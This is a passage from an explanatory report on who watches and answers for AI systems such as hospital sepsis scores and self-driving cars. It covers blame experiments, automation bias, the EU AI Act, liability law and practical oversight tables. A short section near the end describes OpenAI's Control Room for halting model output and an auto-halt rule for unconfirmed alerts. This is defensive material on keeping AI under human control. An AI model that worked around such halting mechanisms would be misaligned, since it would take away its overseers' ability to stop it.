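| Finds and organises documents | Assesses the evidence and makes the recommendation | 5.07 | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Drafts a recommendation with reasons | Can inspect the evidence, revise or reject | 3.94 | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis | Mainly checks for obvious procedural errors, then confirms | 3.32 | 3.87 | 4.76 |

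The reviewer's responsibility fell by 1.69 points from the first version to the last, almost exactly as much as the reviewer's perceived control (1.75 points). This conflicts with a simple version of the crumple-zone claim. If people blamed the nearest human regardless of control, the reviewer's responsibility should have stayed about the same.

The reviewer in the last version still scored 3.87, just below the middle of the scale. That could be too much blame for someone who was there mainly to check procedure, or fair for someone who confirmed a recommendation without examining it. Liu and Li also changed the AI's role, the human's authority and the chances to intervene together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Participants could not rate the developer or the court, so some of the blame they gave the AI may have been meant for the people behind it.

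*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) gave people more candidates to blame. In the first of its three studies, 180 people read about incidents based on real events, such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas, and divided up the responsibility. On average they gave 40% to the programmers, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and only 8% to the AI. None of the candidates was an operator on the spot, so the study doesn't test whether an operator would have taken the blame. It does show that people readily hold the makers of an AI responsible, not just the AI itself.

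Joo then tested whether people blame an AI more if it seems to have a mind. In the third study, 101 people read about a video service that had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. One group read a version that described the AI as named Tony, making intentional decisions and liking to play the guitar. On average, this group assigned 10.2% of the responsibility to the AI and 23.2% to the company, compared with 5.8% and 29.5% in the other group. Both differences were barely significant in a one-sided test and would not have reached the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

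The company's smaller share may also be partly due to the method, because when the total is fixed at 100%, more blame for one party means less for the others. In the second study, people rated each party separately. The AI again got more blame when it had a name and hobbies, but the company's rating was also slightly higher, at 6.04 out of 7 compared with 5.63, though that difference could be chance.

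Organisations sometimes blame the machine. In 2020, only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford Medical Center were in the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, while some administrators and remote workers were on the list. The leadership apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms" for a decision that managers were responsible for.

Joo also cites studies of crashes involving automated cars, in which people who saw the car as more autonomous put more blame on parties such as the manufacturer and the government. This fits Liu and Li's result better than it fits Elish's claim. In another study Joo cites, people who made a decision together with an AI took responsibility for good outcomes but shifted responsibility for bad ones to the AI. An operator and an outside observer could therefore blame different parties for the same failure.

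Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that an AI system that gives reasons for its decisions looks more like someone who can be blamed, which draws attention away from its developers. Explanations may also shift blame to the people affected. A rejected loan applicant who learns that a smaller debt would have changed the result may seem to have had control over it, even if they had no realistic way to pay off the debt.

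The experiments and Elish's account of Three Mile Island may both be right. Liu and Li told participants exactly what the human could and couldn't do, but newspaper readers in April 1979 didn't know about the missing indicators. People may be quite good at matching blame to control once they know who had control. After a real accident, they usually learn what the operator did long before they learn about the design and management of the system. An experiment could test this by giving one group a company's first press release about an accident and another group the full investigation report.

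### What blame can hide

If the operator takes the blame, the organisation may see no need to change anything else. Replacing the operators at Three Mile Island, for example, would not have improved the control room's water gauge. Smith and colleagues think software companies would pay more attention to safety if they could no longer leave clinicians to take the blame.

Fear of blame also gives people a reason to keep quiet about failures. This can do a lot of damage when a fault becomes visible only through several reports, as with the model failures that Owens and colleagues' interviewees described. Suppose five nurses each see one implausible sepsis score in a month, and a committee investigates once it has three reports. If each nurse has an 80% chance of reporting, the chance of an investigation is 94%. If fear of blame halves each nurse's chance to 40%, the chance of an investigation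 falls to 32%. Without an investigation, the fault might keep affecting other patients even if every nurse looks after her own patient well.

Elish and Smith and colleagues reason about incentives, but only data can show how much blame reduces reporting. The effect also depends on the kind of failure. A nurse can report that the software gave an odd score without accusing herself, but if she reports that she followed a wrong score, she is accusing herself as well as the software.

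### Whether accountable people check more

The case for blame is that people take more care when they expect to answer for the result. Psychologists have tested this by making people accountable, which means leading them to expect to have to justify their actions. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* shows the problem accountability would have to solve. In its first study, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses.

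The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. These are errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following on average 3.9 of the six wrong instructions it gave. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right, so they could have avoided every error by checking the gauges and the map. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still performed better than those without it.

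In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces such errors. People held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. It matters what people have to answer for, because someone who has to justify how well they steered has a reason to watch the target and neglect the gauges. Similarly, a hospital that holds nurses accountable only for answering alerts quickly gives them little reason to look for patients the software has missed.

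In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) could find only one other published experiment on accountability and automation, and that experiment's results also favoured accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

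The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in a similar test that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link between feeling accountable and checking in students and commercial pilots. This link may only mean that conscientious people both feel accountable and check their instruments. Pilots already answer for their performance throughout their careers, so making them accountable in an experiment may add little. The same could be true of nurses and doctors.

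Reminding people of their responsibility may achieve even less. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Participants checked its recommendations more thoroughly when told that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Those who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. A hospital policy stating that the clinician remains responsible may therefore help patients less than a list of the cases the model usually gets wrong.

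Wilkins cites a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most if people know about it before they decide and don't know who their audience will be. Blame after an accident can only influence later decisions. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner, and 20 of them expected an interview afterwards. Expecting an interview changed how many resources they shared and how the two players scored, but not how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. According to Wilkins, nobody knows how long such effects last, so they may fade in people who handle many alerts, such as nurses.

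In Skitka's flight task, careful people could find the right answer because accurate gauges were on the same screen. A doctor facing an opaque recommendation often has no comparable way to check it. Fear of blame may then lead her to order extra tests or follow whichever course is easier to defend, but neither necessarily makes her better at telling when the AI is wrong.

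## What the law requires of developers, deployers and operators

Accountability works best when people know beforehand what they will have to answer for. The law can settle this by giving someone a duty to watch a system before it hurts anyone, and by making someone pay if it does. The European Union's 2024 AI Act mainly creates duties to watch. Other laws determine who pays, so the party that must watch a system may not be the one that pays for the harm.

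### The AI Act, from design to incident report

The AI Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. A sepsis score would normally qualify, because EU medical device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Under Article 14, the developer has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output, override it and bring the system to a safe stop. The developer may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. With the renamed data field, for example, the developer could program the score to show a warning whenever a laboratory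 result is missing. It could also write in the manual that hospitals should check their data feeds after every update, which is cheaper, but a hospital where nobody reads the manual would get no warning of the failure.

Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may help, as the warning about errors did in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A nurse may know about automation bias and still have no time to check the score because the hospital has assigned her eleven other patients.

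The Act requires a second checker in only one area, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. Requiring separate checks is sensible, given how much second readers in the breast-screening study missed when they could see the first reader's marks.

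Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must:

- assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- use the system according to the developer's instructions and monitor it on that basis
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- inform the developer and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk
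- report a serious incident immediately, to the developer first
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties cover several of the failures in earlier sections. A hospital could not meet the first duty by naming a nurse who has no power to change or stop the score. "Support" could be read to include enough time, though the Act doesn't limit how many alerts or approvals one person may handle. The duty on input data most closely fits the renamed field, because the hospital controls its own records system.

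The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. If a hospital checks its score once a year and a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, about half of all faults will have begun more than six months before the check, and the logs that show how they started may be gone. The Act also requires the period to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which a court might decide means longer than six months.

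The duty to suspend could also do harm. In the earlier example, a faulty update raised the share of patients that a model missed from 20% to 35%. If the hospital switches the model off, nurses and doctors have to find every patient themselves. Keeping the model running with a clear warning might be safer for a few days, but Article 26 doesn't allow this once the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk.

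Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 72*. The data may come from deployers or other sources. For a sepsis score, most of it has to come from hospitals, because only they know which patients turned out to have sepsis. A developer that already monitors its product under medical device law can add the AI monitoring to its existing monitoring system, as activeMind.legal's *Article 72* shows.

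*Recital 155*, the European Commission's official explanation, refers particularly to systems that continue to learn, but Article 72 also covers models that stay the same.

Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the national authority. The general deadline is 15 days, but it falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread violations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

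These periods all start when the developer or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they never start for a hospital that doesn't notice its score has failed. Under an exception for medical devices, the AI Act requires developers to report only violations of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries go through the older reporting system for medical devices, which obliges manufacturers to report but, at EU level, only encourages hospitals and their staff to do so.

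### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties are not yet in effect. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Staff training in AI ("AI literacy"), in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
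| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Sources disagree about when Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting, start to apply. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates. Formally, the articles already apply, because the Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter and Articles 72 and 73 are in the ninth. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system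 counts as high-risk and no developer has to monitor or report under these articles, so in practice the duties start on the central bank's dates.

One reason the EU gave for the delay was that technical standards were missing. Developers that follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

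Some of the changes have a practical effect on monitoring. The Commission was going to issue a binding template for developers' monitoring plans, but will now publish guidance with a voluntary one. Organisations, which once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, now have to take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where medical device law and similar rules already give equal protection, so that developers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. The provisions it may limit in this way include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a hospital could keep all its duties while some of the developer's are reduced.

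The exemption for older systems matters most for drift. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. The developer can keep selling new copies of the same model. In 2031, a private hospital could install a sepsis score that first went on sale in 2027, and neither the hospital nor the developer would have the Act's high-risk duties.

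The exemption for old models may discourage developers from repairing them. A model can drift even if its design never changes, and if retraining counts as a significant change, a developer that retrains the model to fix the drift loses the exemption and takes on every duty in the Act. Systems for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

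### The missing job title

Even when Article 26 applies, it does not specify who in a hospital should watch the system. Solaiman and Malik (2024), in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, object that it is unclear who would receive the training and the responsibility. They also find no clear account of what counts as a "risk" or a "serious incident" in medicine. The developer decides which remaining risks are acceptable, yet the hospital may be liable for failing to recognise a risk it had no part in assessing.

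The first part of the objection describes a deliberate choice, since Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A rule that suited a university hospital with an AI committee would not suit a clinic with one part-time IT technician. But the Act could have required each deployer to record the name of the person overseeing the system, without prescribing that person's post, and an inspector could then ask to see the record. Without that requirement, a hospital could tell an inspector that oversight belongs to "the clinical team", and the inspector would have to argue about whether that team has the necessary competence and authority.

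The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system's malfunction directly or indirectly leads to. This definition is hard to apply to a sepsis score that misses many patients even when it works properly. If a hospital sets the score's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, a missed case is not a malfunction. If the share caught falls to 50%, some of the missed cases result from a malfunction, but nobody can tell which. The Act doesn't specify how large the fall must be before the hospital has to report it.

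Guidance with worked examples could resolve this. The Act gave the Commission until August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, the draft clarifies definitions and offers practical examples. Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft.

Some deployers seem not to have started preparing for their duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a consultant who helps deployers prepare says that many regard these duties as "the vendor's job". This is one consultant's experience, but it resembles what Owens and colleagues heard in hospitals. Fines may change some minds, since a company that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.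 Each country decides whether to fine its public bodies.

### Paying for harm in the EU

A revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software.

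The new directive makes it easier to prove a case involving an opaque system. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

Manufacturers could traditionally escape liability by showing that the product was sound when they sold it. The directive removes this defence if the defect results from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that ignores drift could therefore be liable for any resulting harm. Courts will have to decide whether retraining a sepsis model counts as a necessary update.

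The directive is of little use against a hospital that failed to monitor someone else's product. Unless the hospital built the system or substantially modified it, the patient has to sue under national law, which usually means proving negligence. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped such patients. A patient who showed that a deployer had not monitored a high-risk system according to its instructions, or had fed it irrelevant data, could have asked the court to presume that this failure caused the system's faulty output. The patient would still have had to show that the output caused the harm.

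The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Some papers, including *Artificial intelligence in hospitals* (Gaddas, Ben Dhiab and colleagues, 2025), still present the directive as part of EU law. The AI Act will require hospitals to monitor AI systems, but without the directive, no EU rule makes it easier for a patient to recover money when a hospital fails to do so.

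### Britain's answer for self-driving cars

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it and a company must accept general responsibility for making sure it continues to drive safely and legally. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. The car must drive to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

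In Britain, a car legally counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or the road, ready to step in immediately. A car that needs a person to catch its mistakes, as Uber's did in Tempe, is therefore not self-driving, and that person is its driver.

In an authorised car, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person commits no offence through the way it drives, so the company is responsible if the car speeds or runs a red light. The car can signal the user to take over, but it must give them enough time and remain safe if they don't respond. The user's protection ends when that time runs out. The Tempe operator got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, which could not have met the requirement for enough time.

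Some cars, such as driverless taxis, will have no user-in-charge. For these, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. Few laws assign the task of detecting problems so directly. The company and the operator must also each nominate an individual to answer for the safety information they give the government, and withholding such information can be a crime.

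Under a 2018 law, if a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software, a sensor or a missed update was to blame.

Most of this, like much of the EU's law, is not yet in force. In June 2025 the British government said it aimed to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no user-in-charge has the Act's protection in December 2026.

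The approach would be harder to apply in a hospital. A car company controls the sensors, the software and the updates, and can collect data from every vehicle. The developer of a sepsis score doesn't control the hospital's records system, its alert threshold or its staffing. Making the developer responsible for everything would be simple, but the developer often can't see the fault.

### American law after a device is approved

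In the United States, the FDA's rules for medical devices continue to apply after a product goes on sale. Manufacturers have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to, and must also report malfunctions that could cause one if they happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt no one. For certain devices, the FDA can also order the manufacturer to study how the product performs in use.

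As in Europe, these deadlines depend on someone becoming aware of the problem. When a patient dies of sepsis, the hospital may not suspect the score, because patients die of sepsis anyway. The FDA also lets developers get advance approval for planned changes, such as retraining a model on new data. This makes it easier to correct drift, but it doesn't cover changes the hospital makes, such as renaming a field. The FDA regulates products and their makers. Its rules don't require a hospital to measure a model's accuracy every month or to appoint someone to oversee it.

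Much of the responsibility therefore falls on doctors and nurses. Galatzan, Dudding and Johnson (2026), in *Closing the Solidarity Gap Requires Closing the Accountability Gap for Patient-Facing AI*, argue that the US relies largely on clinicians' professional licences for accountability, whereas several European approaches divide it more explicitly between developers, deployers and health organisations. Hospitals decide to adopt a system, but liability stays mostly with individual clinicians, who may have little practical chance to opt out. State medical and nursing boards offer them limited guidance on what to do when an AI's recommendation conflicts with their own judgement. The commentary gives no figures on who gets sued, so it is better evidence about the rules than about who is held liable in practice. The contrast with Europe is also smaller for now, because the European duties on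 hospitals haven't taken effect.

Patients can sue developers too, but Solaiman and Malik note that FDA approval shields manufacturers from some claims, depending on the approval route. The Supreme Court has held that the full approval process for the riskiest devices blocks many lawsuits under state law, while the more common clearance, which rests on similarity to an existing product, generally doesn't.

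Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI, including hospitals and individual users, from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rejects, at least as a legal defence, the idea that no one is responsible when a machine acts independently.

AB 316 still lets defendants argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. A developer can no longer blame the sepsis score, but it can blame the hospital for renaming a field, and the hospital can blame the developer for not programming a warning. This is an improvement, because the dispute is then about what people did. But the law doesn't require anyone to watch the system, and a court considers these questions only after someone is hurt and sues.

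At federal level, the newest commitments concern the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports a White House announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could arrive a month before the standards. The deadlines put into practice a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September, which Arnold & Porter (November 2026) discuss in *What's In A Name?*

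An internal team with an outside auditor resembles two of the three lines of defence that banks use, and it gives somebody at each company the job of looking for problems. But the commitments are voluntary, and the December deadline covers only those six companies. A hospital that uses one of their models takes on no new duty to monitor it, and other companies make most hospital software.

### Two faults that nobody notices

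Suppose a private hospital in the EU uses a sepsis score that has been on the market for years. In December 2026, the hospital updates its records system and renames the laboratory field. The score then comes out too low for two months, and a patient dies after being treated late.

The developer had a duty to monitor its product under medical device law, but the hospital had no duty under Article 26, because that article doesn't yet apply to the score and won't unless the design changes. Only the hospital's general duty of care to its patients might have required somebody to check the score, and national courts would have to decide what that duty involves. In Germany, for example, the law presumes that the hospital made an error if the harm came from a risk it could fully control. Courts have applied this presumption to faulty equipment, and a patient's family could argue that a renamed field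 is similar.

The family could also sue the developer. The 1985 directive applies because the product is old. The developer would first dispute that software is a product, then argue that the score was sound when it was sold and that the hospital broke the connection. The family's best answer is that the design was defective from the start, regardless of who renamed the field, because a safe score would have displayed a warning when an important result was missing.

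If the score first goes on sale after August 2028, the hospital would have to assign competent people to oversee it, look after its input data and monitor it according to the manual. The family could sue under the new directive, which would help them with evidence. They would still have to prove the hospital's negligence under national law, though a breach of Article 26 would probably count in their favour.

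Suppose the British Act is fully in force, and a software update makes a company's self-driving cars slightly too slow to stop at pedestrian crossings in heavy rain. The cars fail to give way once every 5,000 crossings. A car that passes 20 crossings a day would do this about once in 250 rainy days, so the person in the seat would probably never see it. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars, it would happen about four times each rainy day.

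The law therefore gives the duty to the party with the best chance of noticing. If a car injures a pedestrian, the user-in-charge is not prosecuted for its driving, the insurer pays, and the government can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The company may still fail to notice the fault beforehand. In Austin, it was the school district that counted Waymo's violations. The government has a duty to monitor how self-driving vehicles perform in general. This monitoring could provide a second source of evidence if it doesn't rely entirely on the companies' data.

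| | Old sepsis score, EU, December 2026 | New sepsis score, EU, after August 2028 | Self-driving car, Britain, full Act in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to watch | The developer; the hospital only under its general duty of care | The developer, and the people the hospital assigns | The authorised company, plus a licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge |
| Who pays | The hospital if negligent; the developer if a court accepts that the software is a defective product | The hospital if negligent; the developer if the software is defective | The insurer, which can recover the money from whoever was at fault |
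| What remains unassigned | Any routine check of the score in the hospital | Which post does the checking, how often, and how large a decline must be reported | Who in the company looks for rare faults, and how many are too many |

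## Ways of assigning oversight

European law will require hospitals to assign competent people to oversee a sepsis score, but each hospital has to decide who checks it and how often. Most available methods provide only one or two of the five things oversight needs (a signal, a duty, understanding, authority and time), so a hospital has to combine methods.

### Drawing who does what

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, developed at the University of York in England, for diagramming responsibilities using statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor can be an AI system, an individual person or an institution. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. An asterisk marks a machine's decisions, actions and omissions, to distinguish a car's failure to brake, for example, from a driver's.

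The diagrams use Hart's causal, role and liability senses of responsibility and add moral responsibility. An actor is morally responsible for an outcome if they brought it about voluntarily and it was foreseeable. Blame also requires that the actor failed to meet a duty or to take ordinary care.

An AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but it can't have duties or deserve blame. The framework takes people's general mental abilities for granted but includes four tests of whether a role is reasonable. The role should be clearly stated, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties.

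*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) adds data and documents to the diagram, with lines showing who uses them, who is subordinate to whom and who acts in whose place. A team that might include clinicians, engineers, safety specialists and lawyers then reviews each task with a list of guidewords, such as "missing", "misassigned", "overloaded", "duplicated" and "late".

For the sepsis score, the team would draw the IT department updating the records system, the records system sending a laboratory result to the model, and the model sending a score to the nurse. Someone then adds the task "check that the result still reaches the model" and has to connect it to an actor. If there is nobody to connect it to, the duty is missing. Lines to both IT and the sepsis committee suggest that the duty is duplicated, and each may leave it to the other. If the line goes to the night nurse,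 the duty is misassigned, because she can't see the data feed.

The York group tried the method on an AI tool it was developing to rate a diabetes patient's risk of complications in the next six months as high or low. The review showed that someone needed to check the software tools used to build the model, and that the clinician was at risk of overload. Many of the proposed remedies for wrong predictions, such as discussing them with the patient and studying the tool's explanations, fell to the clinician. Together, these remedies could lengthen consultations and leave the clinician carrying more risk.

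Ryan and colleagues also diagrammed the Tempe crash, linking the operator's failure to the late warning and to Uber's weak supervision. They worked from the accident report, so the example doesn't show that a diagram would have revealed these problems before the crash. So far, the method has been validated mainly through expert and peer review.

The diagrams mainly help to find missing duties and duties whose holders lack the means to carry them out. Six specialists meeting for two half-days would spend about 48 working hours on a diagram, and they would have to revise it whenever the system changed.

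### One accountable director

Some of the specialists Owens and colleagues interviewed looked to the laboratory director as a model. Under CLIA, the US rules for clinical laboratories, one qualified person is responsible for a laboratory's overall operation. The director can delegate tasks but must make sure people do them and set out each person's duties in writing. The director must also ensure that the laboratory reports results only while the test system is working properly.

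A hospital that appointed such a director for its AI systems would have someone with both the duty to oversee them and the authority to stop them. The role might take a day a week of a senior person's time, plus a deputy. The director would still need some way to learn that a system was failing. The interviews include a case in which a hospital laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before anyone noticed, and if the hospital was in the United States, this happened even though the laboratory had a director.

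CLIA also requires laboratories to test control samples with known values, usually every day, and to take part in outside tests of their accuracy. Laboratories' reliability is therefore weak evidence for the value of directors alone. A hospital could copy the control samples too, by inventing a patient whose correct sepsis score staff already know.

### Thresholds and batches

The schedule of checks limits how long a fault can go unnoticed, as the earlier calculation of detection delays showed. Setting a threshold in advance means a tired analyst doesn't have to decide at night which results require action.

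Suppose a hospital has 200 inpatients, and an important laboratory result is normally missing for 20 of them. That number typically varies by about 4 by chance. If the hospital counts every hour and sends an alert when the result is missing for 29 patients, it will get roughly 200 false alerts a year. An alert at 40 would almost never occur by chance. It would still catch a renamed field, which affects all 200 patients, but it could miss a fault confined to one ward.

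Accuracy is harder to check because there are fewer cases. Suppose the hospital has ten sepsis cases a week, and a fault raises the share that the score misses from 40% to 60%. If staff investigate whenever the score misses at least eight of the ten, they will have a false alarm about once in 80 weeks but only a 17% chance of catching the fault each week. If they instead check 40 cases over four weeks and investigate when the score misses at least 23, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% per check, and the chance of catching the fault is 69%.

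Nobody could verify every score a system produces, which is a good reason to make one person responsible for a batch of results. A sepsis doctor, for example, could sign off a sepsis score's accuracy every four weeks, while nurses answer for bedside care and for reporting odd scores. Reviewing 40 cases at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, which fits the doctor's available time.

In software development, a batch owner who checks a random sample of the week's changes could also have the power to reverse the whole batch. But a random sample of 60 of the 300 changes has an 80% chance of missing any given one, so changes to a payment system should be reviewed individually. A hospital can't reverse last month's scores, so its batch owner can only recheck patients and prevent further harm.

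### Detecting drift without waiting for diagnoses

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested automated drift detection on the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The monitored model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector compared the model's recent outputs with its outputs for earlier patients, so it could run before the recent patients' outcomes were known.

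The detector used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

If the two groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel out apart from chance variation. A large value means the new outputs resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones. A statistical test then estimates how likely such a difference would be by chance.

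The detector found shifts at one hospital after the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests changed. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to detect heart damage. The researchers found no overall shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but they found one in April 2020 when they used a 14-day moving window. Retraining the model when the detector found a shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

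A hospital that uses automated detection still needs engineers to run it and somebody to respond to its alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a daily test would flag about 18 days a year by chance. A detector that monitors only outputs can also miss a fault that makes scores less accurate without changing their overall distribution. Subasri and colleagues simulated deployment on past data and measured the model's accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether staff would have acted on the alarms or whether patients would have benefited.

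### Authority to halt a system

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has built a system called Control Room for stopping its own models. It is one of the safeguards the company set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks jobs on the company's research computers in which models produce output. It can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system fails.

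The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. An earlier rule addressed that delay. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI would halt a process unless someone confirmed within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Under such a rule, the process stops even if no one is awake and confident enough to give the order.

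A hospital can copy this principle, but because a shutdown could harm patients, the automatic response should be a prominent warning on every score, and named people should be able to suspend the score completely. This authority saves time only if staff know who has it and those people can use it without a committee's permission. The main drawback is false alarms, since each one interrupts care and makes staff less likely to believe the next warning.

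### Planning for later risks

A hospital also has to prepare for systems that do more than produce a score. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts the risks of clinical AI into present, transitional and longer-term. It places silent failure in the present and transitional groups, and systems that carry out multistep tasks such as triage with little human review mainly in the later ones. The framework also tests plans against different possible futures and examines the assumptions behind them.

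Under the framework, a hospital would identify who is accountable for each system and set minimum actions that become stricter as the risks grow. The paper recommends standards for detecting drift, regular reporting, separate results for different patient groups, and a response plan that takes effect when performance falls. This could help a hospital see which duties it will need to assign next year. The framework is a proposal based on a reading of the literature, and according to the paper, it needs testing and could produce too much paperwork.

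### An assignment table for the sepsis score

The table below combines several of these methods for the hospital with 200 inpatients. It lists posts, but a working version would also have the names and phone numbers of the people on duty. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to set them from its own records.

| Task | Signal | Threshold | Holder | Deputy | Time limit | Authority to stop |
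|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review changes | Planned change to the records system, laboratory or model | Any change to data the score uses | Informatics lead | Senior analyst | Before launch | Block the change |
| Check inputs | Hourly count of patients with a key result missing | 40 of 200 | IT analyst on duty | IT manager on call | 30 minutes | Put a warning on all scores |
| Check alert volume | Number of alerts per day | Under half or over twice the four-week average | Sepsis nurse | Nursing supervisor | Same day | Put a warning on all scores |
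| Collect reports | Very ill patients with low scores | Three reports in 24 hours | Nursing supervisor | Doctor on call | 30 minutes | Add the warning and start bedside screening |
| Check accuracy | Sepsis cases the score missed | 23 of 40 in four weeks | Sepsis doctor | Second sepsis doctor | Three working days | Suspend the score |
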